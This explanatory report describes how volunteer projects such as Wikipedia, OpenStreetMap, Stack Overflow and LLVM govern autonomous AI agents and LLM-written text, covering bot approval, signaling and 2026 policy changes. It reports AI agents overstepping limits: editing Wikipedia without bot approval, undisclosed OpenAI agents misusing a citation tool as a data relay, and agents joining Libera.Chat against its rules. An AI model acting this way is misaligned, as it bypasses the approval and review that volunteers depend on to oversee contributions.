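# How volunteer-run knowledge projects detect, judge and sanction autonomous AI contributors

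## The communities, their volunteers and the new kind of contributor

Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, Stack Overflow and many open-source software projects accept work from strangers and rely largely on volunteers to check it. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, OpenStreetMap is a map database of the world, and Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Open-source projects consist of code that anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to. All of them developed on the assumption that a person made each contribution, or at least wrote a simple program to make it.

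Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write prose or code on request, began to undermine that premise after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since early 2026 the communities have also encountered autonomous agents. An agent, usually an LLM with access to tools such as a web browser, chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. It can open an account, find an article or a bug to work on, submit a change and argue when somebody objects. Volunteers respond to agents with powers their projects gave them for dealing with people.

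### Who may do what

| Project | Who may contribute | When others check the work | Who can undo it | Who can exclude an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Anyone, on most pages without registering | Mostly after publication | Any editor | Administrators |
| OpenStreetMap | Anyone with a free account | After publication | Any mapper | The Data Working Group |
| Stack Overflow | Anyone with a free account | After publication for questions and answers; before it for newcomers' edits to other people's posts | Experienced users and moderators | Elected moderators and company staff |
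| Open-source code | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | Before the change enters the project | Maintainers | Project owners, from their own project; the hosting company, from the whole site |

On Wikipedia, edits to most pages go live as soon as the author saves them. Volunteers then patrol recent changes or keep a watchlist of articles they care about, and anyone who objects to an edit can revert it, restoring the earlier version from the page's history. But the English edition lets an account create new articles only after four days and ten edits, and on some frequently vandalised pages an established user has to accept a newcomer's edit before readers see it. Only administrators, volunteers whom the community has authorised to block accounts and delete pages, can exclude someone. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, any user may ask for a block, which can be temporary or indefinite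 and can cover the whole site or a few pages. Blocks are meant to prevent damage rather than to punish, so an administrator can stop a misbehaving program without first deciding whether it meant any harm.

On OpenStreetMap, too, a mapper's changes enter the shared database on upload, and other mappers look at them, ask about them or revert them later. Reverting gets harder with time because someone else may have moved the same road. Mappers settle most quarrels among themselves. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Groups* page, the Data Working Group (DWG), which can block accounts, handles the rest, including vandalism and bots "beyond the normal means of the community".

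Prosus, a technology investment company, has owned Stack Overflow since 2021, but volunteers do most of the moderating. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and those with enough points can edit other people's posts directly and vote to close questions. Users also elect moderators, who have greater powers and can delete posts and suspend accounts.

Open-source projects review changes before publishing them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes the usual process. Outsiders cannot change the code directly, so they submit a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, who decides what enters the project, reviews it and merges or refuses it. Maintainers check whether the code works and whether it fits the project's conventions and design. They also weigh the contributor's reputation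 and past dealings with the project.

Maintainers give a lot of attention to contributors who mostly do not stay. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count by Pinto and colleagues, in which casual contributors were 48.98% of the contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, but made only 1.73% of the commits, or recorded changes. Maintainers presumably put up with this because some casual contributors come back.

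Whether a project checks contributions before or after publishing them determines what happens when reviewers fall behind. An unreviewed pull request delays other work but doesn't damage the code, whereas an unreviewed Wikipedia edit is already public. Volunteers remove obvious vandalism from Wikipedia in a median of a few minutes, but plausible falsehoods can last. In May 2005 an anonymous editor falsely wrote in the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that he had been a suspect in President Kennedy's assassination, and the claim stayed up for four months. A fluent LLM-written paragraph with an invented reference is much closer to this kind of falsehood than to obvious vandalism.

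The foundations behind Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap ordinarily leave governance to the volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers and raises its money, but editors write the rules, often through a request for comment (RfC), a structured discussion decided by the strength of the arguments as well as the number of supporters. In a catalogue of data providers, the European Environment Agency (2018) describes the OpenStreetMap Foundation as "supporting, but not controlling" its project.

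Neither separation is absolute. The DWG, part of the OpenStreetMap Foundation, also helps set data policy, and in 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven people in mainland China from all its sites after its own investigation. Such interventions are unusual, so volunteers will normally have to draft, debate and enforce any rule about AI on Wikipedia or OpenStreetMap in their spare time, whereas the company that runs Stack Overflow can impose one.

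### A bot, a person with a chatbot, and an agent

Automatic editing is much older than LLMs. The first Wikipedia bot appeared in 2002, and one early bot, rambot, turned American census data into short articles on towns. Such bots follow fixed rules, and Wikipedia's editors approve each one before it runs.

A programmer might write a bot that replaces "goverment" with "government" wherever it occurs. The programmer chose the task once, and other editors agreed to it. Nobody reads the individual edits before they appear, and hardly anyone needs to, because a volunteer who has looked at twenty has a fair idea of what the next thousand will be like. When the bot makes a mistake, such as correcting a misspelling that belongs in a quotation, it makes the same mistake each time, so one change to the program fixes it.

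A student might ask a chatbot for a paragraph on the history of a village church and paste it into the article. The student chose the article and made the edit, but may not have read the paragraph, let alone looked up its references. People who use LLMs differ enormously in how carefully they check the output. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) describes a careful user, the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer, who prompted GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in each day's featured article. Over a month it suggested 56, and Bayer confirmed 38. Someone who had acted on all 56 without checking might have put as many as 18 new mistakes into some of the encyclopedia's best articles.

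Suppose someone tells an agent to improve Wikipedia's coverage of Alpine geology and goes to bed. By morning the agent has opened an account, picked eleven articles, rewritten sections of each and, after an editor reverted one of the rewrites, defended its work on the article's talk page. Its operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can stop it, chose the aim but none of the edits, and no human read them before they went live. If the agent had been sending pull requests instead, as agents now do, the maintainer might well have been the first person to read the code.

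The spelling bot, the student and the agent differ in who chose the action and who read the result before it was public. A reviewer sees only an account name and some text, and contributors seldom disclose the rest. Raskin and colleagues studied 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work, and found that contributors had disclosed using AI in 14% of them. Because the sample includes only flagged work, and a few of those contributors may have used no AI at all, the figure should not be generalized to all AI users.

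Real cases are also less clear-cut than the example of the Alpine geologist. After Wikipedia's editors banned one agent, it wrote about the experience in what looked like its own protest. Gizmodo reported that its operator then conceded he "might have suggested" the subject. In such a case, even the operator may not be able to say clearly who chose the action.

An agent's edit may also have little to do with the encyclopedia, so asking whether it improves the article may miss its purpose. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that had tried to edit its wikis without the disclosure and approval it expects of bots. Some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool as a relay for fetching data from other websites (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

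### What effort used to tell a reviewer

Open contribution rests on the usually unstated assumption that making something takes effort. A person had to find and read a source to add a decent paragraph to Wikipedia, or understand at least the relevant part of a program to fix a bug in it. Plenty of hard-working newcomers still got things wrong, but few people spend an evening on something they do not care about, so a reviewer could take a careful-looking contribution as some evidence that the contributor cared. The reviewer could then assume good faith, as Wikipedia's editors ask of one another, treat a mistake as honest, and spend ten minutes explaining it to a newcomer who might learn from it and later become a reviewer.

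Economists would call a submission's polish a signal, a visible trait that stands in for a hidden one. Polish is evidence of care only to the extent that careful contributors produce it more often than careless ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of careful contributors and 10% of careless ones once sent in polished work. A polished submission then raised the odds that its author was careful ninefold. If an LLM lets 90% of careless contributors produce the same polish, a polished submission no longer changes those odds.

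That calculation holds even when most of the generated work is good. If 95 of every 100 generated submissions are correct but the five faulty ones look exactly like the rest, somebody still has to check all 100 with the same suspicion, and the 95 good ones take far more effort to review than they took to submit. A better model makes each submission more likely to be correct, but reviewers still don't know which ones they can skip.

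Code review offers some evidence that reviewers think this way. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its automated tests without requesting further explanation. For documentation, 85.4% were likely to accept a human's change and 66.9% an AI's. For refactoring, which rearranges code and should leave its behaviour alone, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. Since the tests had passed in every case, respondents presumably wanted some assurance that a person had understood the change. The survey probably overstates the gap, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. The researchers treat the gap as an upper bound.

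Many respondents to the same survey tied good faith to visible effort. Of 128 usable answers about effort, 57.0% described a kind of reciprocity, in which reviewers gave more time and teaching to people who had visibly worked on their submissions. In 45.3% of answers, reviewing code with little visible human work was described as less personal and more like checking for danger. One respondent called such a submission "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in", and another objected to an exchange that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". A minority, 17.2%, said that quality and ownership mattered, regardless of how the code was written. Respondents as a group did not want to refuse AI work outright, but they wanted a person who could explain it and would answer for it.

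Many had already moved to signals that are harder to fake. Asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82.4% gave great weight to a professional response to the first round of feedback, and only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues reason that responding well is hard without understanding the change. That seems right for the student with the chatbot, at least if the student writes the reply. The reasoning is much weaker for an agent, which can answer every comment politely and with technical literacy for as long as the reviewer keeps commenting, without any person behind it learning anything.

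The researchers applied signaling theory after they had collected the answers, so the survey illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Because the survey covers only code, it doesn't show whether Wikipedia's patrollers or OpenStreetMap's mappers have changed their habits in the same way. However, AI makes it easier to produce a polished encyclopedia article, just as it does a polished pull request.

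It also applies to a workforce that was already thin. English Wikipedia has about 7.27 million articles, 818 administrators and some 252,000 editors who made at least one edit in the past month, or roughly 29 articles per editor. Bjork-James gives this low ratio of editors to articles as the practical reason the Wikimedia Foundation decided to build AI tools that help editors rather than tools that write articles, since there are too few people to patrol and fact-check a new influx of automatic text.

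## Getting permission before automated editing

On Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, people normally edit first and others object afterwards. Both communities make an exception for programs, and Wikipedia's dates from about twenty years before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who wants software to edit without a person checking each change must first describe the work and get agreement, because a program can make thousands of changes before anyone notices that the first one was wrong.

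### Rambot and the first rules for bots

In October 2002, the Wikipedia editor Derek Ramsey ran Rambot, an early bot that created articles on American towns by putting census figures such as population, area and income into a fixed set of sentences. Within about a week it had created some 30,000 articles in an encyclopedia that previously had fewer than 60,000. Some editors were glad that every town now had a page that locals could improve. Others complained that the articles all read alike. The bot's edits also pushed human edits off the list of recent changes that volunteers patrol.

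Editors responded by writing rules for bots, and developers added a flag that let the site hide bots' edits from that list. Rambot's influence is clearest in the rule on mass page creation. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires editors to get approval before creating articles on a large scale with an automated or semi-automated tool. Editors never fixed a number for "large-scale", though a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50" met no opposition. Since a 2022 RfC, most mass-created articles must also cite at least one independent, reliable source that plausibly covers the subject in depth.

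These are the English edition's rules. Other language editions write their own, and some have been far more permissive. By 2013, a program called Lsjbot had created about a million short articles across several of them.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

An operator first files a request for approval on a public page. The request has to state precisely what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will assist it. It should also link to discussions where other editors agreed that they wanted the work done. Applicants should be editors in good standing who have already done the kind of task they want to automate. Approval covers the task, not the program or the person, so the operator of a bot that removes deleted categories from articles has to ask again before using it to remove deleted files.

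The bot gets its own account, usually with "Bot" in the name, and its user page must prominently identify the operator's account. The operator is responsible for every edit and for repairing any damage, and must answer questions promptly and politely. Replies should come from the operator's own account, because a bot account should do nothing outside its task, including answering messages about itself. An agent that defends its edits on a talk page breaks this rule even if the edits were good.

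The request then stays open for comments, with no fixed deadline. Operators often have to post a notice on the noticeboards for the areas their bot would affect, because agreements among a few people on a quiet page have frequently caused trouble once the wider community heard of them.

The Bot Approvals Group makes the decision. Its members are volunteers with programming experience whom the community has chosen to supervise bots. A member usually approves a short trial first and sets its length. During the trial, the bot makes real edits slowly enough for people to check them, while the operator reviews the results and corrects mistakes. The group can then approve the task, decline it or extend the trial. It sometimes skips the trial for simple and uncontroversial tasks, especially if it already trusts the operator. The policy encourages operators to publish their code but does not require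 it.

After approval, a bureaucrat, a volunteer who can grant certain account rights, gives the account the bot flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. That is a lot of trust to grant after a short trial, because most patrollers will not see the bot's edits unless they look for them, though they keep checking those of human newcomers.

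Any editor may ask on the bots' noticeboard for a bot's approval to be re-examined, which can lead to new conditions, removal of the bot's flag or withdrawal of approval for the task. A malfunctioning bot can be stopped faster, because many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block the account. Administrators can also block an unapproved bot on sight. The policy quotes an editor known as Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence, since people can get into trouble for driving without one even if they drive well, and having one doesn't allow them to speed.

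The group has authority only over bots, not over operators or their behaviour, so a complaint about an operator goes through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution.

Some tasks are almost impossible to get approved. Under the policy, unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. The bot that replaces "goverment" with "government" would probably be rejected unless its operator could show in advance that it would make no mistakes, even in quotations. Editors can agree to make an exception, as they have for reverting vandalism. ClueBot NG has done that since 2010, using a neural network trained on past vandalism, and nobody can predict exactly which edits it will undo. Wikipedia's editors accepted that it would wrongly revert a certain proportion of good edits in return for quickly removing a great deal of vandalism. They were willing to approve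 a program they could not fully predict, as long as it had one narrow job and they could measure how often it made mistakes.

### OpenStreetMap's code of conduct

OpenStreetMap has no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group. Its *Automated Edits code of conduct* leaves most of the work to the person who wants to make the change and any mappers who join the discussion.

The code covers any edit, whatever its speed or volume, in which the person in control does not review each object individually. That includes bot edits, imports of outside data, find-and-replace in an ordinary map editor, and even changing tags by hand without adequate review. (A tag is a label, such as "highway=residential", that map software uses to identify what a line on the map represents.)

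Mappers first document the plan on a public wiki page. They should give their name, preferably their real one, and contact details. They should explain why the change matters and describe in detail the algorithm that will decide which objects change and how. They also link to past consultations, record when or how often the edit will run, and explain how other mappers can opt out.

The proposer then discusses the proposed edit wherever the affected mappers are likely to see it. A change to one country's roads belongs on that country's forum or mailing list, and a change to bus stops should also go to the public transport list. If the local community mostly talks in a Telegram group, the proposer should raise it there too, but must keep a permanent record of the discussion and decision on the community forum or the wiki.

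OpenStreetMap's code sets no minimum waiting period for objections. If a few people object to a widely accepted plan, the proposer should try to understand their reasons and, if they still can't agree, consider leaving the objectors' edits or area alone. If resistance is broader, the proposer should reconsider the whole plan. Even a large majority does not settle the matter, because OpenStreetMap works by consensus.

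A new bot should make only a few edits at first. An approved bot should have its own account and wiki page. Scripts in general can use a separate account or another accepted method to make their changes identifiable, but every batch of edits must carry a tag marking it as mechanical and a link to the documentation. The operator must also keep the data needed to reverse the edits. An operator who follows these steps will not face an immediate block at the first complaint, though other mappers may still revert the work. Mappers may quickly revert an automated edit that skipped the process.

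A few kinds of edits, such as reverting vandalism and correcting blatant typos, need no discussion. But the right correction for a typo is not always clear. The value "playground=swingy" looks like a misspelling of "swing", though the mapper may have meant "springy", a playground animal that rocks on a spring. Perhaps because of cases like this, nobody can get blanket approval for a vague plan to fix misspelled tags. Each extension of a plan needs its own discussion and consent.

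### A build-fixing bot for LLVM

Both procedures date from when bots were simple scripts, but a similar process has since worked for a bot that uses an LLM. LLVM is a large open-source collection of tools for making compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. Developers can build LLVM with several build systems, including Bazel, which matters mainly to Google and a few other users. LLVM's contributors don't have to keep the Bazel files working, so Google's engineers were fixing them by hand several times a day.

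In *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, a proposal on LLVM's public forum, engineers at Google asked to automate the repairs. When a Bazel build broke, the bot would first try a conventional tool that adds missing dependencies. If that failed, it would send the problem, along with the change that caused it, to an AI agent built on Google's Gemini models. The bot would test each of the agent's suggestions by running the build and give up after a set number of failed attempts. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, would submit a working fix as a pull request, and a human maintainer would review it and decide whether to merge it.

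The engineers had tried the agent on every Bazel breakage between November 1 and December 15, 2025. It produced fixes for about 85% of them. More than 80% of the fixes were identical to the ones people had written, and some of the others contained unnecessary but harmless additions. The result slightly overstates the AI's contribution, since the conventional tool could have handled around 40% of the breakages by itself.

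Several contributors objected. One feared reviewing generated pull requests would burden the community, and asked who would own the code. Another worried the model might reproduce code under an incompatible licence, and thought no automated system could take responsibility for a submission as LLVM expected people to. A third asked why a person could not look at each fix before submitting it, which would have satisfied the "human in the loop" policy LLVM was then drafting.

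The proposers and their supporters replied that the people who would review the fixes were largely the people asking for the bot. A few Google employees had done over 85% of the reviews on the last 500 closed Bazel pull requests. Requiring human review before submission as well as after it would therefore mean much the same people checking the same few lines twice. One contributor argued that LLVM's general policy should forbid such bots but that this one deserved an exception, because it touched only a peripheral part of the project, a human still reviewed every change, and the problem was narrow enough for an LLM to handle well. Another proposed publishing the bot's scripts and prompts so that the community could inspect them, and enforcing a limit to the Bazel directory so that the model could never change how LLVM behaved for anyone else. The engineers said that their tooling already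 enforced the limit and that they were open to publishing the scripts.

LLVM accepted the proposal. The argument about reviewers seems to have been decisive, but it does not apply as easily to Wikipedia, where an operator's mistakes mostly affect volunteers who never asked for the bot.

### An agent with only a general direction

The Bazel bot contains an agent, but it easily fit the old approval procedure. It was much easier to approve than a general-purpose agent because its proposers could say what it would do, which files it would touch and how anyone could tell whether a fix worked.

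An operator who tells an agent to improve Wikipedia's coverage of Alpine geology cannot state precisely what the bot will do, as the request for approval requires. Other editors cannot say whether there is consensus for the task either, because it could involve anything from repairing a broken link to rewriting the history of a scientific dispute. The equivalent plan would also fail under OpenStreetMap's code, because the operator has no algorithm to describe and cannot get blanket approval. According to Gizmodo's summary of a blog by TomWikiAssist, an agent that Wikipedia's editors blocked in March 2026, the agent was given an even looser instruction, to edit Wikipedia, and picked the articles without human approval.

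The trial is a problem too. If a bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake, the group can be fairly confident that its true error rate is below 6%, because a bot with that error rate would do this only about once in twenty attempts. The group can be even more confident about a fixed-rule bot, which tends to repeat its mistakes. But the calculation assumes that later edits will resemble those in the trial. If an agent spends its trial editing articles about glaciers and moves on to living politicians the week after, its 50 good edits are weak evidence of how well it will edit articles about politicians.

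The program may also change after approval. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, and the company that supplies the underlying model can replace it without the operator doing anything. Wikipedia lets operators make small changes to an approved bot without asking again, but larger changes need discussion. That policy was written when the operator's code determined nearly everything a bot did, and it gives no guidance on whether a new model counts as a small change.

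Human editors may also fail these tests. Nobody asks a new editor for a precise plan, and someone who writes well about glaciers may write poorly about politicians. But people start slowly and in public view, and other editors come to trust them as they see their work. A bot flag removes much of that scrutiny. An operator could avoid the difficulty by splitting the agent's work into narrow tasks and requesting approval for each, as the Bazel engineers did for theirs, but this would remove most of the agent's appeal.

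### Does the rule on bot-like editing already cover agents?

In mid-February 2026, Wikipedia's editors started a thread titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" on the Village Pump, the site's main pages for general discussion. According to *TomWikiAssist*, a March 2026 article on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia, the thread had by then drawn over 140 comments from more than 36 participants. One participant called AI "an existential threat to the project today".

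Some participants thought the existing rules were enough, citing the bot policy's passage on bot-like editing. It covers high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would not make, whether they come from a bot, a person with a script or a person working unaided. The user must stop the disruption or may be blocked. This rule is attractive because administrators need not prove what is operating an account. Similarly, one participant said that whether TomWikiAssist was an agent or a person playing a prank made "no meaningful difference in how we proceed".

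Others replied that an agent can be a concern even when it keeps to the pace and volume of a human editor. TomWikiAssist edited this way, and the passage does not obviously apply to such agents. The participant who saw no difference between an agent and a prankster thought anyone in the thread could build an agent that would edit Wikipedia unnoticed.

The doubters are right about the wording of that passage. It concerns speed or scale combined with harm, so it doesn't cover an agent that edits slowly and competently. But those who thought the rules sufficient could have made a stronger case from the rest of Wikipedia's bot policy, which covers automated editing generally. The policy defines bots as making changes that need no further human decision after launch, and it requires approval for every task in which they edit pages or create accounts. An agent left to edit overnight is therefore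 a bot at any speed, and an administrator may block it for lacking approval even if it has done no harm.

The two camps were partly answering different questions. Administrators already have the authority to stop an agent once they know about it. Speed and volume used to help them find out, because an unapproved bot making hundreds of edits an hour was easy to notice. Nothing in the approval procedure replaces that clue. An honest operator of a general-purpose agent also has no realistic way to comply with the policy, so in practice it forbids such agents, although it was written with something else in mind.

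Operators may also fail to realise that an old rule applies to them. Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, had this problem with a set of rules that together excluded agents. Its staff assume that an LLM may take any action its software permits, bots may not join a channel without the channel operators' permission, and staff may ban software prone to breaking these rules. People kept connecting agents anyway. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that several of them had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy did not affect their software. The meeting therefore discussed whether to make the policy more explicit, and someone had already drafted a change to the network's FAQ. This is a decent argument for Wikipedia to mention agents by name, even if its present rules cover them.

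English Wikipedia does not appear to have adopted an approval rule specifically for agents since the debate began, though it tightened its guideline on AI-written text in March 2026. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new version, said it addressed problems with both people and agents (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). But the guideline covers article content, not who or what may operate an account, so the bot policy would still apply to an agent that only sorted articles into categories. Greig's report shows that the Wikimedia Foundation likewise held OpenAI's agents to the old standard for bots in October 2026.

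In June 2026, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said of AI, "We would not let it edit directly because you can't really trust it enough" (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Wales cannot make that a rule alone. He also suggested that agents could alert human editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, which would require no editing rights.

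## Rules on AI-written text in wikis, maps and question sites

Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article does not need bot approval, because a person made the edit. Volunteers therefore needed rules about the text itself to keep such paragraphs out. These rules also apply to agents, since an LLM writes nearly everything an agent posts.

### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow was the first to restrict AI-written text. On December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the site's moderators temporarily banned posting its output. Their main reason was that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The wrong answers usually looked good and took almost no effort to produce, and often only someone who knew the subject and read closely could spot the errors. Users had already posted thousands of these answers, more than the volunteers could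 check.

The site already judged quality by letting users vote answers up or down, but voting works only if enough knowledgeable people read an answer before others rely on it. The moderators banned text because of where it came from, giving up some correct answers so that they would not have to read all the incorrect ones.

The ban later became permanent and grew to cover "all use of generative AI" in posts. It forbids copying an LLM's answer or having an LLM reword an answer the user wrote. A dispute with the company over how moderators could enforce the ban led many of them to strike in 2023.

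Models now write far better code than they did in 2022, so the moderators' argument about error rates is much weaker. Their argument about effort still holds, because a wrong answer takes seconds to generate and much longer to refute.

### How English Wikipedia reached its rule

Wikipedia's editors also saw the danger early, but they took more than three years to agree on a comparable rule. Willemien Froneman's 2026 study in *AI & Society* reconstructs the process up to 2025 from page histories, talk pages and requests for comment. Two comprehensive proposals failed, even though editors widely agreed that AI-generated text was a serious threat.

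One of these drafts, a moderate one, is preserved as Wikipedia's failed proposal for a large language model (LLM) policy. It would have let editors use LLM output if they checked it by hand, including the references, and disclosed which model they had used. Others could have removed text that broke these conditions. Editors who wanted a ban could oppose the proposal as too permissive, and those who thought existing policies were enough could oppose it as unnecessary.

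The more a proposal tries to settle, the more people will find something in it to oppose. Froneman calls this the "comprehensiveness trap". Suppose a proposal has ten provisions and, for each one, a random 8% of editors object. Every provision then has 92% support, but about 57% of editors object to at least one. If they all vote against the whole proposal, it fails.

Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, gives much the same explanation. (Reports from March 2026 give Lebleu's first name as Ilyas, while IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), published in October, gives it as Ellia.) According to Lebleu, the vast majority of editors opposed AI content but disagreed about exactly how to deal with it, so early attempts at wide-ranging policies failed. Editors instead made progress with narrower rules on AI images, drafts and discussion comments. In August 2025 they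 also agreed to let administrators delete certain unreviewed AI-generated pages without the usual discussion.

Wikipedia's first guideline on writing articles with LLMs was just as narrow. After an RfC in October 2025, editors adopted a rule that LLMs should not be used "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", which became a guideline on November 24 (Willison, 2025). The guideline then consisted of little more than that sentence, and its official summary was "Don't do it." This left an obvious gap, because someone could still have an LLM add six paragraphs to an existing article or rewrite it entirely.

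A proposal to replace the sentence with something more substantial failed, but the closing statement recorded "consensus for better guidelines" in the spirit of the draft, which suggests that many editors wanted a stronger rule but not that wording. Lebleu then proposed another version, written with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and remove AI-generated errors. Editors accepted this version on March 20, 2026.

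*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media, gives the RfC's result as 40 to 2. RightThisMinute's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content With 2 Exceptions* gives it as 44 to 2, and Adair mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors. The difference hardly matters, because support was overwhelming on either count and an RfC is not strictly a vote. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper Wikipedia's editors produce, places the RfC closer to consensus than to voting.

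Lebleu told 404 Media that the mood had been changing, "with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry". Reports to administrators about LLMs had multiplied over the preceding months, and editors could not keep up. The new rule only partly fits Froneman's argument that narrow rules succeed where broad ones fail. It is short and leaves the details of translation to another page, but it prohibits far more than the sentence it replaced. Perhaps a broad rule can pass once enough people have had to clean up LLM-written text.

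### What the English rule allows

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content", with exceptions for copyediting and translation.

Editors may ask an LLM to suggest corrections to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. For example, if a geologist writes that warm summers "may have contributed" to a landslide and the model shortens this to "contributed", the sentence reads better but is now more certain than the source.

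Early versions of the guideline allowed "refinements", which later versions narrowed to "basic copyedits". Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rule but is not policy, takes this to mean correcting spelling, punctuation, capitalization and simple formatting. An editor may also occasionally use the model to cut a redundant phrase or split an overlong sentence. Anything that requires fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting, which the guideline prohibits.

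A separate guideline also lets editors use an LLM to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. According to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the translator must know the foreign language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. The translator should also remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources. 404 Media had earlier reported on editors whose LLM translations introduced errors.

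The ban still allows an editor to ask an LLM whether an article repeats itself or contradicts its own summary box, or to ask for an outline or a critique, and then decide what to do with the answer. Bayer's daily search for errors with GPT-5 would therefore still be acceptable, as long as Bayer checked each suggestion and wrote the correction. But editors should not paste raw LLM output into a draft with the intention of fixing it later.

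An agent working unattended overnight cannot use either exception, because both require a person to review the result. The copyediting exception also covers only text the editor wrote.

### Other language editions

German Wikipedia's editors voted 208 to 108 to prohibit text created or edited with LLMs. The vote ended on February 15, 2026, about a month before the English edition acted. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) contrasted the ban with the softer approach of the English edition, which then relied on finding and deleting bad AI text. Within five weeks, the English edition's new rules had removed most of that difference.

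| Use of AI | English edition | German edition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting article text | No | No |
| Correcting one's own text | Basic copyedits, after human review | Spelling and grammar |
| Translating from another edition | Yes, under a separate guideline | Yes, if a person fully checks the result |
| Research and finding errors | Yes, if the editor assesses the results | Yes, if the editor assesses the results |
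| Writing discussion comments | No, though an LLM may help express a person's own ideas | No, beyond spelling and grammar |
| Editing without human review of each change | Only with approval as a bot | No, if the tool uses AI |

The German ban expressly covers discussion pages as well as articles, which even some of its supporters thought excessive. The English guideline covers only articles, but the information page also discourages generated comments. Other editors may strike out or hide such comments, and repeated misuse can lead to a block. The reasoning is that Wikipedia makes decisions by discussion, and a comment that doesn't express anyone's thoughts adds nothing to the discussion. Someone who writes English as a second language may still use an LLM to check grammar. In practice, the German and English rules therefore differ fairly little, mostly in how much help with phrasing a person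 may accept.

The German rule addresses agents more directly. It bans AI tools that edit without human review of each change, so nobody has to work out whether an old bot policy applies.

About 66% of German voters supported the ban. Some opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision should require a two-thirds majority, which would have been 211 of the 316 votes, three more than the ban received. The same level of opposition might well have defeated the English proposal, since it is hard to claim consensus when a third of participants disagree.

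The Decoder presents the German ban as at odds with the Wikimedia Foundation, whose strategy for 2025 to 2028 treats AI as a tool for authors. But the ban still allows research and error detection, two of the uses named in that strategy.

Spanish Wikipedia is stricter than either, banning LLM use without exceptions, according to Particle News' *English Wikipedia bans AI-written articles with narrow carveouts*. Taken literally, the ban would rule out even a translation that a fluent editor had checked line by line. On Korean Wikipedia, by contrast, volunteers began using an LLM tool called WikiVault, and *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how it reshaped the edition. An operator whose agent works in several languages therefore has to follow several sets of rules.

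### OpenStreetMap

The only AI posts the OpenStreetMap Foundation's board has addressed are those on the project's forums. In *The Unilateral Decision on the Moderation Policy by the OSMF*, a forum discussion, a mapper pointed out that the board's June 2025 minutes mention "an increasing number of Bot and AI posts to the forums". The mapper's "cursory understanding" is that moderators will treat accounts that post LLM spam like any other spam accounts. The moderation team's guidelines allow appeals to the board.

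As the discussion's title suggests, not everyone liked how the Foundation had made the decision. The same mapper replied that public consultations in OpenStreetMap get little feedback, even on more important and controversial questions, but agreed that one could still make sense.

OpenStreetMap appears to have no rule specifically about map edits made by LLMs. Its code of conduct on automated edits applies whenever nobody reviews each object individually, so it covers an agent that adds opening hours to 400 shops overnight. It does not cover a mapper who asks a chatbot to convert a shop's posted hours into the right tag format, checks the result and uploads it. General rules still apply to that mapper, including the ban on copying from other maps without permission. An agent could easily break that ban if it looked up a shop on a commercial map.

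Mappers have worked with AI on these terms for years. Since 2019 they have been able to use Rapid, an editor that shows roads a computer-vision system has detected in satellite images. A person is supposed to check each road before adding it to the map. OpenStreetMap can more easily manage without a rule on origin because most of its data is not prose. A speed limit of 50 has no writing style that might reveal an LLM, and anyone who passes the sign can check it.

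### Should volunteers judge origin or quality?

Wikipedia's older policies require text to be neutral, free of copied material and checkable against published sources. According to the information page, the near-blanket ban is "not strictly necessary", because editors could already remove bad LLM text under those policies. The ban shifts the work to whoever wants to keep a passage, who must show that it complies. Editors who are certain or nearly certain that an LLM wrote the passage may act without identifying any false statement in it.

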